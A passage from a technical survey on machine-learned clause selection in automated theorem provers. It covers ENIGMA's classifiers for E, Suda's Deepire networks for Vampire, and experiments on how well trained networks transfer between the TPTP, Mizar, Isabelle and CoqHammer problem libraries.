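A graph neural network can distinguish the rows without using names. The program builds a graph with a node for every clause, every symbol and every distinct term or literal, and links each expression to its parts. All nodes of one kind start with the same list of numbers. In each of several rounds, every node updates its list from those of its neighbours. Only the node for P is connected to the negated conjecture, ¬P(f(f(a))), so the lists for P and Q soon differ. The network also scores clauses in batches, alongside clauses that E has already activated, so a score can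 depend on what the search has found so far, whereas the earlier classifiers scored each clause separately.

E alone solved 14,966 of 57,880 Mizar problems, with 10 seconds for each on a single processor. After three rounds of the loop, it solved 24,347 with the anonymous trees and 23,262 with the graph network, each mixed equally with E's own ranking. The name-based versions had achieved comparable results. There was no separate test set, but E first solved each additional problem before its guidance had been trained on a proof of it. The last set of trees took 40 minutes to train, and the last graph network took 32 hours. The graph networks also solved problems that the trees did not, and the one that best complemented the best trees added 2,045 solutions.

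### Learning without an ordering

Besides clause selection, E has a hand-written term ordering and rules that limit which literals may take part in inferences. In *Make E Smart Again*, Goertzel (2020) removed both, leaving only clause selection by weight and age. The weakened prover solved 3,872 of the 57,880 problems with 5 seconds per problem, compared with 14,526 for a strong ordinary strategy.

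Training the weakened prover on its own proofs more than doubled the first figure. When Goertzel added proofs from stronger strategies to the training data, the total rose to 13,805, and a further experiment with more such data reached 15,990. The weakened prover now solved more problems than the ordinary strategy. Researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment with Vampire in 2026. But ordinary E with a name-based ENIGMA had already solved 25,562 problems, so in 2020 learning was far more effective when it was added to the hand-written restrictions than when it replaced them.

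### Filtering clauses by their parents

E must score every clause it derives before adding it to a queue, which becomes slow in long runs. In *Fast and Slow Enigmas and Parental Guidance*, Goertzel, Chvalovský and colleagues (2021) tried three ways to reduce this scoring time. They tested each on 2,896 Mizar problems excluded from the training data, with 30 seconds per problem unless stated otherwise. E's automatic mode solved 1,020 of these problems, and E with boosted trees solved 1,390.

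The first change moved the graph network to a server with four graphics cards, which scored clauses for many copies of E at once. E then solved 1,529 problems, compared with 1,371 when the network ran on ordinary processors for 60 seconds. The graph network now did better than the trees, though the time limit does not count the graphics cards' work.

The second was to let boosted trees screen the clauses first, so that the graph network scored only those that passed. This raised the total to 1,602.

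The third, parental guidance, sets aside some inferences based on their two parent clauses. A clause from differential geometry and one from graph theory, for example, rarely produce anything useful together. When E combines two clauses, a set of boosted trees uses the features of both parents to estimate how likely the result is to be needed in a proof. If the estimate is below a threshold, E puts the new clause into a "freezer" before simplifying or scoring it. Parental guidance raised the total for boosted trees from 1,390 to 1,553. Combining all three changes gave 1,632, or 56.4%.

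Part of the gain probably comes from the half of the clauses that E selects using its own ranking. A classifier that only ranks clauses doesn't affect those selections, but while a clause is frozen, E can't select it by either ranking.

If the passive set runs empty, E takes the frozen clauses back, so the filter cannot make E wrongly report that no proof exists. But the passive set never runs empty if E keeps generating other clauses forever, as it does with the Q-clauses in the domino problem without a term ordering. The freezer therefore does not make the search fair, and it protects completeness less fully than Goertzel and colleagues suggest.

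E later used these filters together to prove that the closure of the set of rational numbers between a and b is the interval from a to b, endpoints included. The human proof in Mizar takes 80 lines. E derived about 400,000 clauses. Parental guidance froze 134,000 of them, a check for subsumed clauses removed 84,000, and the screening trees rejected 64,000. The graph network scored the remaining 125,000 in 176 batches. E activated 4,883 clauses and found a proof of 359 steps.

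### The Mizar evaluation

Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues (2023) combined these methods in *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50*, with experiments that ran from April 2020 to September 2021. They used 90% of the problems for training, 5% for development and 5% for the final test, which again had 2,896 problems.

The problems come in two versions. In the easier version, the prover gets the lemmas used in the human proof, along with some background facts. In the harder version, it can use anything earlier in the library and has to choose its own premises. Hammers work in this harder setting. A hammer is a tool that sends a goal from a proof assistant to an automated prover and rebuilds the resulting proof inside the assistant.

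| Premises supplied | Method | Time per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those of the human proof | Best single ENIGMA | 30 s | 56.4% of test problems |
| Those of the human proof | Best single ENIGMA | 120 s | 59.7% of all problems |
| Chosen by people or by machine | All runs combined | No common limit | 75.5% of all problems |
| Everything earlier in the library | Best single ENIGMA | 30 s | 40.7% of test problems |
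| Everything earlier in the library | Portfolio of 95 short runs | 420 s | 58.4% of test problems |

The figures for all problems overstate performance on new problems, because nine tenths of the problems were available for training. The 75.5% is also the share of the library proved by any automatic method over 17 months of attempts, so a user could not expect that rate from a single run. Those attempts used many systems, including Vampire with a network that reads only a clause's derivation.

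The 58.4% is the best estimate of what a Mizar user would get without help. In Kaliszyk and Urban's evaluation, a portfolio with the same time limit had solved 40.6%. Better clause selection accounts for only part of the rise, because ordinary E also gained a good deal from better premises. With the new premise selection, the best 420-second combination of runs on the development problems solved 49.4% with ordinary E, 53.0% with Vampire, and 57.7% with ENIGMA's graph networks. In another comparison, the same version of ENIGMA solved 870 problems with premises from a simple method that looks for similar theorems, and 1,089 with premises chosen by a graph network.

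A machine can choose better premises than a human did. One theorem in the library concerns which Fibonacci numbers a prime can divide. Its human proof is a 122-line induction, which the provers could not reproduce. The premise selector instead found an earlier lemma, that the greatest common divisor of the m-th and n-th Fibonacci numbers is the Fibonacci number whose index is the greatest common divisor of m and n. The prover used this lemma to prove the theorem in 159 steps.

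Jakubův and colleagues also ran the trained system on a newer version of the library with 13,370 new theorems, more than half of which used new terminology. Given the premises of the human proofs and 120 seconds, ENIGMA solved 5,934 of the new theorems and ordinary E solved 3,751. Both success rates were lower than on the old library, but ENIGMA solved 58% more theorems than E, compared with 56% more on the old library. This is the strongest evidence that ignoring names works, because a classifier that relied on names would have had no information about the new symbols.

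### Isabelle

Isabelle is another proof assistant, and its hammer, Sledgehammer, is probably the most widely used. Goertzel's doctoral thesis, *Learning Inference Guidance in Automated Theorem Proving* (2023), reports that ENIGMA solved 25.5% more Sledgehammer problems than E's automatic mode. This put it level with CVC5, a leading prover of a different type, and each solved many problems the other did not.

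In *The Isabelle ENIGMA*, Goertzel, Jakubův and colleagues (2022) applied the ENIGMA method to Isabelle but trained new classifiers. They exported 276,363 problems from Isabelle and trained on 90% of them. Names would have been of little use to the classifiers because the export doesn't keep them consistent. For example, the natural numbers may be called "nat" in one problem and "nat2" in the next.

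Most of the Mizar problems are whole theorems, while the Isabelle problems are goals that a user meets in the middle of a proof. Once reduced to the premises they needed, the solved Isabelle problems averaged about 10 clauses and the solved Mizar problems 36.

Clause selection was responsible for only part of the 25%, and learned premise selection and parental guidance contributed to the rest. E's best single strategy at the start solved 5,532 of 13,818 development problems. Changing one setting in the translation to clauses raised this to 5,881 without any learning, and learned clause selection then raised it to 6,293, a further 7%. The first round of training slightly lowered the development score, to 5,468, while raising the score on the training problems. The classifier had evidently learned details of the training proofs that did not carry over to the development problems, and the development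 score improved only after further rounds.

### Are the labels too noisy?

In the 77-activation run on the domino problem, the useful clause ¬P(x) ∨ P(f(f(x))) gets a negative label because the proof does not use it. Together with P(a), this clause gives P(f(f(a))) in one step, which contradicts the negated conjecture. A refutation that uses it can take just five activations, and no refutation takes fewer. A classifier trained on that run alone would learn to avoid the clause.

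The main remedy is to collect many proofs of each problem. A clause used in only some of them then appears with both positive and negative labels, and a classifier that estimates probabilities will tend towards the share of those labels that are positive. In 2019 the ENIGMA-NG paper called for learning from alternative proofs. For the 2023 evaluation the training data grew to more than three million proofs, with hundreds for some problems. In some rounds the researchers used at most six proofs per problem, or only the shortest, the longest and one in between, to keep easy problems from dominating the data.

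Other parts of the method limit the harm from a wrong label. Repeating the positive examples makes the classifier less likely to reject a clause. E may still select a clause that the classifier wrongly rejects, because E's own ranking usually determines half of the selections.

The 2019 boosted trees correctly classified 99% of the positive clauses in their training data, but only 83% of those in proofs of newly solved problems. For negative clauses, accuracy fell from 93% to 73%. Wrong labels and overfitting may each explain part of this drop, but the experiment cannot separate their effects.

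The 2021 work on parental guidance compared two rules for labelling pairs of parent clauses. The strict rule labelled a pair positive only if the clause it produced ended up in the proof, while the lenient rule required only that E had activated the clause. On the 2,896 development problems, E solved 1,397 without a filter, 1,411 with a filter trained on the lenient labels, and 1,489 with one trained on the strict labels. The strict rule's advantage suggests that useful clauses with negative labels were not the main problem. The lenient rule probably did worse because it also counts the earlier classifier's mistakes as good choices, so the new filter learns to repeat them.

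## Deepire: a neural network inside Vampire

Deepire is a version of the prover Vampire that uses a neural network to choose clauses. Martin Suda, of the Czech Technical University in Prague, built the first version in 2021 and a very different one in 2025. Both had to avoid the slowness that held back the first networks in E.

### Judging a clause by its derivation

Suda's 2021 network scores a clause using only its derivation, meaning the axioms it came from and the rules that combined them. In the domino problem, resolving clauses 1 and 2 gives P(f(a)), and resolving clauses 4 and 5 gives Q(g(b)). If all input clauses carry the same label, both conclusions have the derivation "resolution of an input with an input", so they get the same score, although only P(f(a)) is relevant. The method therefore needs problems that share axioms, so that the program can recognise each axiom and give it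 its own label.

Each axiom label has its own learned list of numbers (64 in the first experiments). Each inference rule has a small network that computes the list for a conclusion from the lists for its parents. Another small network turns a clause's list into a score, and the clause counts as promising if the score reaches a threshold.

This takes little computation because the prover usually already has the parents' lists when it derives a clause. The new clause needs only one application of a small network, regardless of its length or the depth of its derivation. Clauses with identical derivations also share one stored result.

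Suda saved further time by scoring clauses only when they come up for selection. In the best set-up, Vampire makes one selection in three by its usual mixture of age and weight. For the other two, it goes through the waiting clauses in the same order, scores each one as it comes up, and takes the first promising one. Most clauses are still waiting when Vampire finds a proof, and many of them never need a score. Together, stored results and delayed scoring cut the network's share of the running time from 73% to 33%. Without them, nearly all of the benefit of using the network disappeared.

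### Early results on SMT-LIB and Mizar

Suda first tested this on 20,795 problems from SMT-LIB, a library of problems involving arithmetic, arrays and other standard theories. Vampire itself adds axioms such as the commutativity of addition for these theories, so it can give them the same labels in every problem. The network had 31 labels for these axioms and one for everything that came from the user.

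With 10 seconds per problem, Vampire solved 756 problems without the network and 1,066 with it, a gain of 41%. Of those 1,066 problems, 439 had not been solved in the earlier run that supplied the training data, which solved 734. When Vampire instead used a hand-written rule for limiting the use of theory axioms, which Suda had helped to develop, it solved 816.

The best result came from lowering the threshold slightly, so that more clauses counted as promising. The original threshold gave 1,036 solutions and a much stricter one gave 825. Rejecting a needed clause evidently does more harm than accepting a useless one, which is consistent with ENIGMA improving when its positive examples were repeated.

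The network could not replace the ordinary rules. Vampire solved 190 problems when it selected promising clauses first and used age only to order them, but only 55 when it sorted all clauses by their exact scores.

*Vampire With a Brain Is a Good ITP Hammer* (Suda, 2021) then applied the method to the 57,880 Mizar problems on which Jakubův and Urban had tested ENIGMA. The proofs used for training contained 43,080 named axioms, and Suda gave separate labels to at most the 2,000 most common. The program also marked the clauses from the conjecture and estimated how closely each axiom was related to it. With 10 seconds per problem, the number of problems Vampire solved rose from 20,197 to 26,014. Two more rounds of training, with up to 5,000 labelled axioms, raised this to 28,947, 43% more than at the start.

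The best ENIGMA run available for comparison solved 25,397 problems in the same time. It had started from a weaker strategy, which solved 14,933, so ENIGMA's relative gain was larger. Across all runs of both provers, Vampire solved 6,356 problems that ENIGMA had not, and missed 1,250 that ENIGMA had solved.

Most of the gain depended on giving the axioms separate labels. When Suda trained a network without them, Vampire solved 21,400 problems, only 6% more than with no network. Hiding which inference rules were used had a smaller effect, reducing the total from 25,686 to 24,544. A larger network that used lists of 256 numbers classified clauses slightly better than one that used lists of 128, but it was slower, and Vampire solved about 500 fewer problems with it.

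TPTP problems come from many sources and mostly don't share named axioms, so Suda expected guidance based only on derivations to be weak on them.

### Setting the weights once

An even cheaper design runs a network only before the search begins. Vampire's ordinary weight rule counts every symbol as 1. Bártek and Suda (2023), in *How Much Should This Symbol Weigh?*, trained a graph network to choose a weight w(s) for each symbol s in a problem. The weight of a clause C is then

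W(C) = Σ n(s, C) · w(s),

where n(s, C) is the number of times s occurs in C. All variables share one weight. During the search, the prover only has to add up numbers, as it does anyway.

Suppose in the domino problem the network gives the symbols in the conjecture (P, f and a) and the variables a weight of 1, and Q, g and b a weight of 3. P(a) then weighs 2, ¬P(f(f(a))) weighs 4, and ¬P(x) ∨ P(f(x)) weighs 5, while the lightest Q-clause, Q(b), weighs 6. A prover that always takes the lightest clause activates these three P-clauses first and derives P(f(a)) and ¬P(f(a)), which weigh 3 each. It activates those next and reaches the contradiction after five activations, the fewest possible.

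Bártek and Suda paired each clause C⁺ from a proof with each clause C⁻ that the prover had selected in the same run but not needed. Training increases the network's predicted probability that C⁺ is the better choice, which is 1 / (1 + exp(W(C⁺) − W(C⁻))). They kept every weight above 1 so that selection by weight stays fair. When they allowed negative weights, Vampire sometimes derived endless chains of ever longer clauses, each lighter than the one before.

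On 3,149 TPTP problems excluded from training, Vampire solved 1,402 with equal weights and 1,494 with learned ones, a gain of 6.6%. The network often gave symbols from the conjecture a weight close to 1, which favours clauses related to the goal. A hand-written rule that multiplies by five the weight of every clause not derived from the conjecture has a similar effect. Vampire solved 1,463 problems with this rule, which is about two thirds of the gain from learned weights.

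On one problem in set theory, the network also gave high weights to symbols from the axioms of infinity and regularity, which Bártek and Suda suspect were rarely useful in the training proofs. The comparison leaves out the time spent computing the weights, which in their prototype was about as long as the search itself.

### The 2025 network

Suda's 2025 system, which he calls Deepire 2.0 in his slides, combines a graph network that runs once with two recursive networks that run throughout the search. Like the later versions of ENIGMA, the system does not use symbol names.

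The graph network runs only once, after Vampire has translated the problem into clauses, whereas ENIGMA's had to run again for each new batch of clauses. After eight rounds of updates between neighbouring nodes, it outputs a list of 32 numbers for each symbol and each input clause. The two smaller networks use these lists as their starting values.

A recursive network follows the derivation, as in 2021. It computes each derived clause's list from a learned list for the inference rule, the main parent's list, and the average of any other parents' lists. The input clauses no longer need axiom labels, because their lists come from the graph network. In the domino problem, P(f(a)) and Q(g(b)) can therefore get different scores.

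The other recursive network follows the syntax of the clause, as ENIGMA's did, but takes its lists for the symbols from the graph network. It adds the lists for a clause's literals to get the list for the clause. Suda gave all variables the same list to keep the network simple, so the network cannot distinguish Likes(x, x), "everyone likes themselves", from Likes(x, y), "everyone likes everyone".

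Vampire also computes twelve simple features of each clause:

- its age and its weight
- the number of positive literals and the number of negative ones
- whether all its literals are equations, and whether none are
- the number of variable occurrences, and their share of the weight
- whether it descends from the conjecture
- two measures of how closely its symbols are linked to those of the conjecture
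- the number of temporary assumptions it depends on, which arise when Vampire splits clauses into independent parts (a technique called AVATAR).

The two lists of 32 numbers and the twelve features make 76 numbers. A final network with one middle layer of 256 numbers turns them into a single score.

Before each selection from its single queue, Vampire scores the new clauses in bulk, which is much faster than scoring them one by one. By then it has often simplified or deleted many of the clauses, and those never need a score.

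### How the network generalizes age and weight

Both of the traditional measures follow the same pattern as the recursive networks. As a feature in Deepire, age means the depth of a derivation. An input clause has age 0, and a derived clause is one step older than its oldest parent:

age(C) = 1 + max(age of the parents of C).

Weight follows the syntax in the same way. A constant or variable weighs 1, and a compound expression weighs one more than its arguments together:

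weight(f(t₁, …, tₙ)) = 1 + weight(t₁) + … + weight(tₙ).

In the first domino proof, P(f(a)) has age 1 and weight 3, and P(f(f(a))) has age 2 and weight 4. The formulas for age and weight each compute a number for the whole from the numbers for its parts. The recursive networks use a list of 32 numbers instead of a single number, and a function learned from proofs instead of a fixed rule such as "add one to the largest".

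Suda wanted the network to be able to learn the old heuristic, so that training could start from something known to work and improve on it. The derivation network could learn to count steps, but also to treat some inference rules as better signs than others. The syntax network could learn to count symbols, or to give some symbols more weight than others, as in the 2023 system.

A single fixed score cannot exactly copy the alternation between two queues, because it always ranks the same one of two clauses first. A prover that alternates may choose an old, heavy clause now and a young, light one next time.

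### The training rule

At every selection in a trace, the exponential formula from the first section, known as softmax, converts the scores of the waiting clauses into a probability p(C) for each clause C. Training adjusts the network's parameters to increase log p(C) for the clauses that ended up in the proof.

The direction of the adjustment is given by the gradient, which measures how fast log p(C) changes as each score rises. Since log p(C) = s(C) − log Σ exp(s(D)), where the sum runs over all waiting clauses D, the gradient is 1 − p(C) for the score of C itself and −p(D) for the score of any other waiting clause D.

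Suppose three clauses are waiting, with scores 2, 1 and 0, and only the second belongs to the proof. The exponentials of the scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107.

| Clause | Score | Probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.665 | −0.665 |
| Second (in the proof) | 1 | 0.245 | +0.755 |
| Third | 0 | 0.090 | −0.090 |

The rule raises the proof clause's score and lowers the other two. It lowers the first much more than the third, because the first wrongly had the highest score. The gradients add up to zero, since only differences between scores affect the probabilities. If the program could add these amounts directly to the scores, the second clause's probability would rise from 0.245 to 0.551. But it can only change the parameters, in small steps, and all clauses share them. Each step therefore also changes the scores of similar clauses in other problems,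 which is how the network generalizes.

If several waiting clauses belong to the proof, the program averages their gradients. If the second and third clauses were both in the proof, the averages would be −0.665, +0.255 and +0.410. The third clause would get the largest increase because it has the lower score of the two proof clauses.

The program next averages over the selections in each trace, and then over the problems. A proof found after 10,000 selections therefore has no more influence than one found after ten. If a problem has several traces, the program can average over them first, so each problem still counts equally.

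ENIGMA pools the clauses that the prover selected and learns to tell the useful ones from the rest. Suda's rule also uses clauses that the prover never selected, and compares each proof clause with the alternatives available at the time.

### How this differs from textbook reinforcement learning

Suda took the training rule from REINFORCE, a standard method of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. Over many attempts, it learns to choose actions that lead to more reward in total. REINFORCE changes the parameters θ after an action C by

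θ ← θ + α · r · ∇ log p(C),

where α is a small step size, r is the reward that followed, and ∇ log p(C) is the gradient with respect to the parameters. Here, the action is the selection of a clause, and the state would be everything the prover has derived so far.

Deepire's clause scores don't depend on the current state of the search. A clause gets its score when it enters the queue and keeps it for the rest of the search. For example, if the active set already contains P(f(a)), selecting ¬P(f(a)) would complete the proof, but the score of ¬P(f(a)) can't rise to reflect this. The network also can't carry out a plan such as "first find a clause of this kind, then one of that kind".

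Suda had practical reasons for accepting this. If scores changed during the search, Vampire would have to keep rescoring and re-sorting a passive set that may contain millions of clauses. It is also unclear how a network could use such a large, unstructured collection, in which the prover pursues many possible proofs at once. The best hand-written heuristics also ignore the state, except to track which queue comes next. A fixed score still allows some flexibility, because a clause's rank depends on which other clauses are waiting.

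In another departure, Deepire gives a reward of 1 to every clause that ended up in the proof and 0 to every other, and it learns only from successful runs. The most faithful reward would be a single point for finding a proof, but the program would then have to work out which of thousands of selections had contributed. In slides for a June 2025 talk, Suda describes the decision as refusing to play the "honest, super-sparse reward game".

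REINFORCE also learns only from the actions the program took, whereas Deepire learns from every proof clause in the passive set, even when the prover selected a different clause. REINFORCE makes one adjustment after each batch of attempts, but Suda trained on the same traces many times. He set aside a fifth of the traces and stopped training when the network no longer improved on that fifth.

With these changes, the method is close to ordinary learning from labelled examples. Suda notes that its formula for adjusting the parameters is essentially the same as ENIGMA's. The main remaining element of reinforcement learning is the cycle in which Vampire searches with the current network, collects new proofs and trains on them.

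### Results on TPTP

Suda took 19,477 first-order problems from TPTP, chose 15,000 at random for training and kept the other 4,477 for testing. Each attempt had a limit of 30 billion processor instructions, or about 10 seconds. The first traces came from Vampire's default strategy, which alternates equally between picking clauses by age and by weight and solved 46.3% of the training problems.

After 24 rounds, which took about a day on a server with 128 processor cores, the guided prover solved 56.2% of the training problems. It solved 54.5% of the test problems, which was 17.8% more problems than the default strategy. This is the highest test result from any round, so it may slightly overstate the prover's performance. But the training and test results were close, so most of what the network learned carries over to new problems.

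A second training run raised the gain on the test problems to 20%. In each round, Vampire attempted every problem five times, with the input shuffled differently each time. Once a network was guiding it, varying amounts of random noise were also added to the scores. This produced more varied proofs to learn from. Suda also meant to give more influence to problems that the prover had only recently solved, but Chvalovský and colleagues later found that a programming error had kept this from affecting training. They did find it useful to keep learning from older traces, another part of the scheme, and they kept each trace for up to five rounds.

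The network made each choice slower, so the gain came from better choices. Suda estimates that the network used about a third of the computation, although his separate figures add up to 39%: 31% for scoring clauses during the search, 6% for the graph network and 2% for loading the model. The guided prover reduced activations by an average factor of 5.5, and it needed more activations than the default strategy on only 7.2% of the test problems that both solved.

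Because of the start-up work, the guided prover also solves nothing in about the first third of a second, when the default strategy already solves many easy problems. The network would therefore be a disadvantage with a very short time limit.

Suda also compared the network's gain with that from AVATAR, a major advance for Vampire when it was introduced, and found that the network's was much larger. In the 2023 experiment, which used a different basic strategy, learned symbol weights had improved Vampire about as much as AVATAR did.

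### Starting from random weights

In another training run, Suda guided the first round of searches with a network with random parameters instead of the default strategy, then trained the network in later rounds on the proofs it had found. The final network still solved more problems than the default strategy, but fewer than the network first trained on the default strategy's proofs.

A network can therefore learn good clause selection without any examples from the hand-written rules. But its features included age and weight, so it did not have to discover them. The result also depends on the library. TPTP has many problems that can be solved by selecting clauses in almost any order, and enough slightly harder ones for the network to improve step by step. In one run with a shorter time limit, the default strategy solved 6,529 problems, and about 970 of them needed no clause selection. On a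 library with only hard problems, a prover guided by a random network might never find a first proof for the network to learn from.

### Which parts matter

Suda trained versions with some parts removed to see what each part contributes, using a limit of 10 billion instructions per problem. Removing any one of the derivation network, the syntax network and the twelve features reduced performance only slightly, because the other two could largely make up for it. With only one of the three, the guided prover was at best barely better than the default strategy. The syntax network alone did worse than the derivation network alone.

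This helps to explain why the 2021 network failed when it selected clauses by itself. A derivation alone seems to contain too little information to guide the whole search, even with the new training rule and the graph network. It is unclear how much of the progress came from the training rule and how much from the richer description of the clauses, because nobody has yet trained the 2025 network with ENIGMA's method for comparison. Suda lists this comparison as future work.

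Halving the lists from 32 numbers to 16 clearly reduced performance, and halving the middle layer from 256 to 128 reduced it somewhat less. Lists of 48 may have been slightly better than 32, but training with much larger ones might have exceeded the server's 500 gigabytes of memory. Four rounds in the graph network worked about as well as eight, while sixteen were clearly worse, mainly because the network then generalized less well to new problems. Chvalovský and colleagues later used five rounds.

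### Problems that no prover had solved

TPTP gives every problem a difficulty rating between 0 and 1. The maintainers run the available provers on the problem and leave out any prover if another one solves all the same TPTP problems and more. The rating is the share of the remaining provers that fail, so 0 means that all of them solve the problem and 1 means that none do.

In a separate experiment, Suda trained on the whole first-order part of TPTP with a limit of about 39 seconds per attempt. Over 30 rounds, which took 12.4 days, Vampire solved 130 problems with a rating of 1. Earlier provers had solved some of these, giving them a lower rating at the time, but 49 had no recorded solution by any prover. For eight problems, it was not previously known whether the conjecture followed from the axioms.

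The experiment had no separate test set, but it did not need one here, because the default strategy that supplied the first traces had solved none of the 130 problems. Vampire therefore had to find the first proof of each one with a network trained on other problems. The total combines successes from 30 rounds, and no single network is known to solve all 130. For comparison, the default strategy solved two problems with a rating of 1, each in only one of five attempts and close to the time limit.

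A problem can have a rating of 1 even if mathematicians have already solved it. TPTP includes many theorems that people proved long ago but that general-purpose provers cannot prove. The Robbins problem, a question in algebra that a specialised prover settled in 1996, still had a rating of 1 in 2023. So the 49 solutions are new for automated provers, but many of the theorems may have been proved before.

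## One method tried on four problem libraries

Suda's 2025 experiments used only TPTP problems for training and testing, with the test problems chosen at random. They did not show whether the method works on the problems that hammers send to provers, or whether a network trained on one kind of problem helps with another. Chvalovský and colleagues tested both in 2026. They trained the same kind of network on each of four libraries, then tried each network on the other three.

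### The libraries and the set-up

Vampire can read all four libraries directly, because each uses the TPTP file format:

- TPTP itself, without its non-theorems and its arithmetic problems, which leaves 15,500.
- The 57,880 Mizar problems from the ENIGMA experiments, in the easier version that supplies the premises of the human proof.
- The 276,363 problems that the ENIGMA team exported from Isabelle.
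- 82,366 problems from CoqHammer, the hammer for the proof assistant Rocq.

Each attempt had a limit of 32 billion processor instructions, or about 12 seconds, which is within the usual range for hammers. Training ran for 25 rounds. A round on TPTP took about 90 minutes, so training there took about a day and a half.

For Mizar and Isabelle, the researchers picked 15,000 problems at random for training and another 5,000 for testing. They used 30,000 training problems for CoqHammer, because the default strategy solves so few of them that a smaller set would have supplied few traces. The 5,000 CoqHammer test problems came from separate, self-contained Rocq packages, which prevents closely related lemmas from being divided between the training and test sets, as can happen with a random split. The researchers used all of TPTP for training, because holding out test problems would have shrunk an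 already small library.

### Gains within each library

| Library | Training problems solved, without → with network | Test problems solved, without → with network | Gain on test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPTP | 8,511 → 10,864 of 15,500 | no test set | – |
| Mizar | 4,733 → 10,098 of 15,000 | 1,543 → 3,101 of 5,000 | 101.0% |
| Isabelle | 6,435 → 8,788 of 15,000 | 2,178 → 2,715 of 5,000 | 24.7% |
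| CoqHammer | 2,813 → 9,799 of 30,000 | 399 → 772 of 5,000 | 93.5% |

The network helped on every library. On Mizar it doubled the share of test problems solved, to 62%. The best single ENIGMA run had solved 56.4% of its own test problems from this library in 30 seconds, though on different machines.

The 27.6% gain on TPTP comes from problems that were also available for training. Chvalovský and colleagues argue that it still reflects generalization, because Vampire finds the first proof of each new problem before the network trains on it. But that training makes the problem easier to solve again in later rounds, so the 20% Suda measured on separate test problems is a safer estimate.

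CoqHammer had the largest gain in training, 248%, but that gain shrank the most on the test problems, possibly because of the stricter split. If so, the results from random splits somewhat overstate how well the Mizar and Isabelle networks would do on a new project, where no lemmas are closely similar to those in the training data. The network nearly doubled Vampire's score on the CoqHammer test problems, but Vampire still solved only 15% of them.

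The libraries also differed in how much training was useful. On Mizar, the test score kept rising through all 25 rounds. On Isabelle, it hardly changed after the fifth round and peaked at the tenth. The training score there still kept rising, so the later rounds mostly fitted the network to its training problems. More training problems might help, since the 15,000 used were about a twentieth of the Isabelle export.

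### Networks that do worse than no network

Over time, each network got better on the library it was trained on and worse on the others. Eventually, Vampire solved fewer problems from those other libraries with the network than with its ordinary rules of age and weight.

One apparent exception was a network trained on TPTP, which improved Vampire's results on Mizar, but 1,840 of the TPTP problems are exports from Mizar. When the researchers trained a new network without these problems, it soon fell below the default strategy on Mizar, like the others. They also trained a network on TPTP without the 1,276 problems from Isabelle's hammer, and it did no better on Isabelle.

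The result surprised them most for TPTP, to which people have contributed problems from many fields for decades. If a network could learn general principles of proof search from any of the four libraries, TPTP would be the most likely one. With about 15,000 problems, it may be too small.

When a network fails on a library it wasn't trained on, it usually scores many of the proof's clauses too low. In the TPTP example described earlier, the Rocq-trained network ranked one needed clause about 8,000th and gave most of the proof's other clauses much lower scores than the TPTP-trained network did.

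### What the networks adapt to

Chvalovský and colleagues suspect that the networks mostly learn to handle each library's encoding of its problems, and learn much less about how to guide a prover in general.

Proof assistants distinguish types of object, such as numbers and sets, and an export to first-order logic has to express these types. The Mizar export uses type guards, which are extra conditions, so "Every person is mortal" becomes ¬Person(x) ∨ Mortal(x). The Isabelle export uses type tags, which are functions wrapped around terms, so the same sentence might become Mortal(person(x)). The first clause has two literals and an extra predicate, while the second has one literal and an extra function. Although both express the same statement, Deepire's graph network starts from quite different graphs for them, and every later score depends on the network's output.

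The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Removing the Mizar problems from TPTP showed that the TPTP network had learned something specific to Mizar, but that could be the encoding, the typical shape of Mizar's axioms, or the kind of mathematics. A direct test would translate one library in two ways, train on the first translation and test on the second. Chvalovský and colleagues instead compared the scores that different networks gave to the same clauses, problem by problem, and found no single dominant explanation.

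One comparison suggests that a network can fail when the number of irrelevant axioms changes, even if the source and encoding stay the same. TPTP contains two versions of one Mizar theorem, one with only the premises of the human proof and one with everything earlier in the library. Both come from the same export tool as the Mizar training problems. The Mizar network proved the short version in 338 activations, the TPTP network in 389, and the TPTP network trained without Mizar problems in 2,034. The TPTP network also proved the long version, but the Mizar network did not, probably because it had trained only on problems without superfluous premises.

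Hand-written settings have a similar weakness. For each library, the researchers had a program search Vampire's options for the best single strategy. The strategies tuned for TPTP and Mizar both beat the default on those two libraries, while the ones tuned for Isabelle and CoqHammer did worse than the default on them. The pattern was nearly reversed on the Isabelle and CoqHammer problems. One difference is that the TPTP and Mizar strategies add short names for terms in the conjecture, the idea from Twee that Schulz tested in E. The Isabelle and CoqHammer strategies do not, and they also select mostly by age, at ratios of 16 to 1 and 4 to 1. Which search strategy works well therefore depends on the library, whether a person, a program or a neural network finds the strategy. Networks differ mainly in how reliably they do worse than the default on other libraries.

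### One network for all four libraries

Chvalovský and colleagues remedied this by combining the four training sets into one of 75,500 problems and running the same 25 rounds on it, which took 17 days. The network was no larger than before.

On TPTP, Vampire solved as many problems with this network as with the one trained on TPTP alone. It reached 99.4% of the specialised network's score on Mizar, 101.4% on Isabelle and 95.3% on CoqHammer.

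The network's size was therefore not what prevented transfer. The researchers think that the graph network recognises the kind of problem and that the scoring adapts to it. If so, the combined network may be closer to four separate networks, one for each library, than to one that can handle problems in general. Testing it on a fifth library would help settle this, but the study has only four. The distinction hardly matters for a hammer, because its developers know which proof assistant the problems will come from and can include such problems in the training.

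### Earlier reports of transfer

These results seem to conflict with those of NIAGRA, a guided prover that Fokoue and colleagues described in 2023 as a successor to their system TRAIL. NIAGRA also runs a graph network over the input clauses first and uses the output as the starting point for scoring. Its developers reported considerable success in transferring what it had learned between three problem sets, MPTP, M2k and TPTP.

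Chvalovský and colleagues point out that MPTP and M2k both come from Mizar. Transfer between them is therefore like transfer between two samples of the same library. The third set contained fewer than a thousand TPTP problems, and the NIAGRA paper does not give the rule for selecting them. TPTP contains well over a thousand Mizar problems, so some of the problems in this set may also have come from Mizar.

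So the two studies need not contradict each other. In the 2026 study, too, the one network that helped on a foreign library had Mizar problems in its training set. The later study also tested transfer between libraries with clearly different origins and encodings, and no network helped there.

### Removing the ordering restrictions

Ordering restrictions, such as the one that ruled out the endless chain of Q-clauses in the domino problem, need careful design. They have to remove as many useless inferences as possible while still allowing the prover to refute every contradictory set of clauses.

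Chvalovský and colleagues turned off the ordering to see how far a network could compensate, as Goertzel had done with E in 2020. The table shows the share of TPTP problems that Vampire solved in about 12 seconds.

| Inference rules | Without network | With network |
|---|---|---|
| No ordering restrictions | 40.4% | 61.3% |
| Default, with ordering | 55.3% | 70.3% |

(The default figures are slightly higher than those in the first table because the final evaluation did not shuffle the input.)

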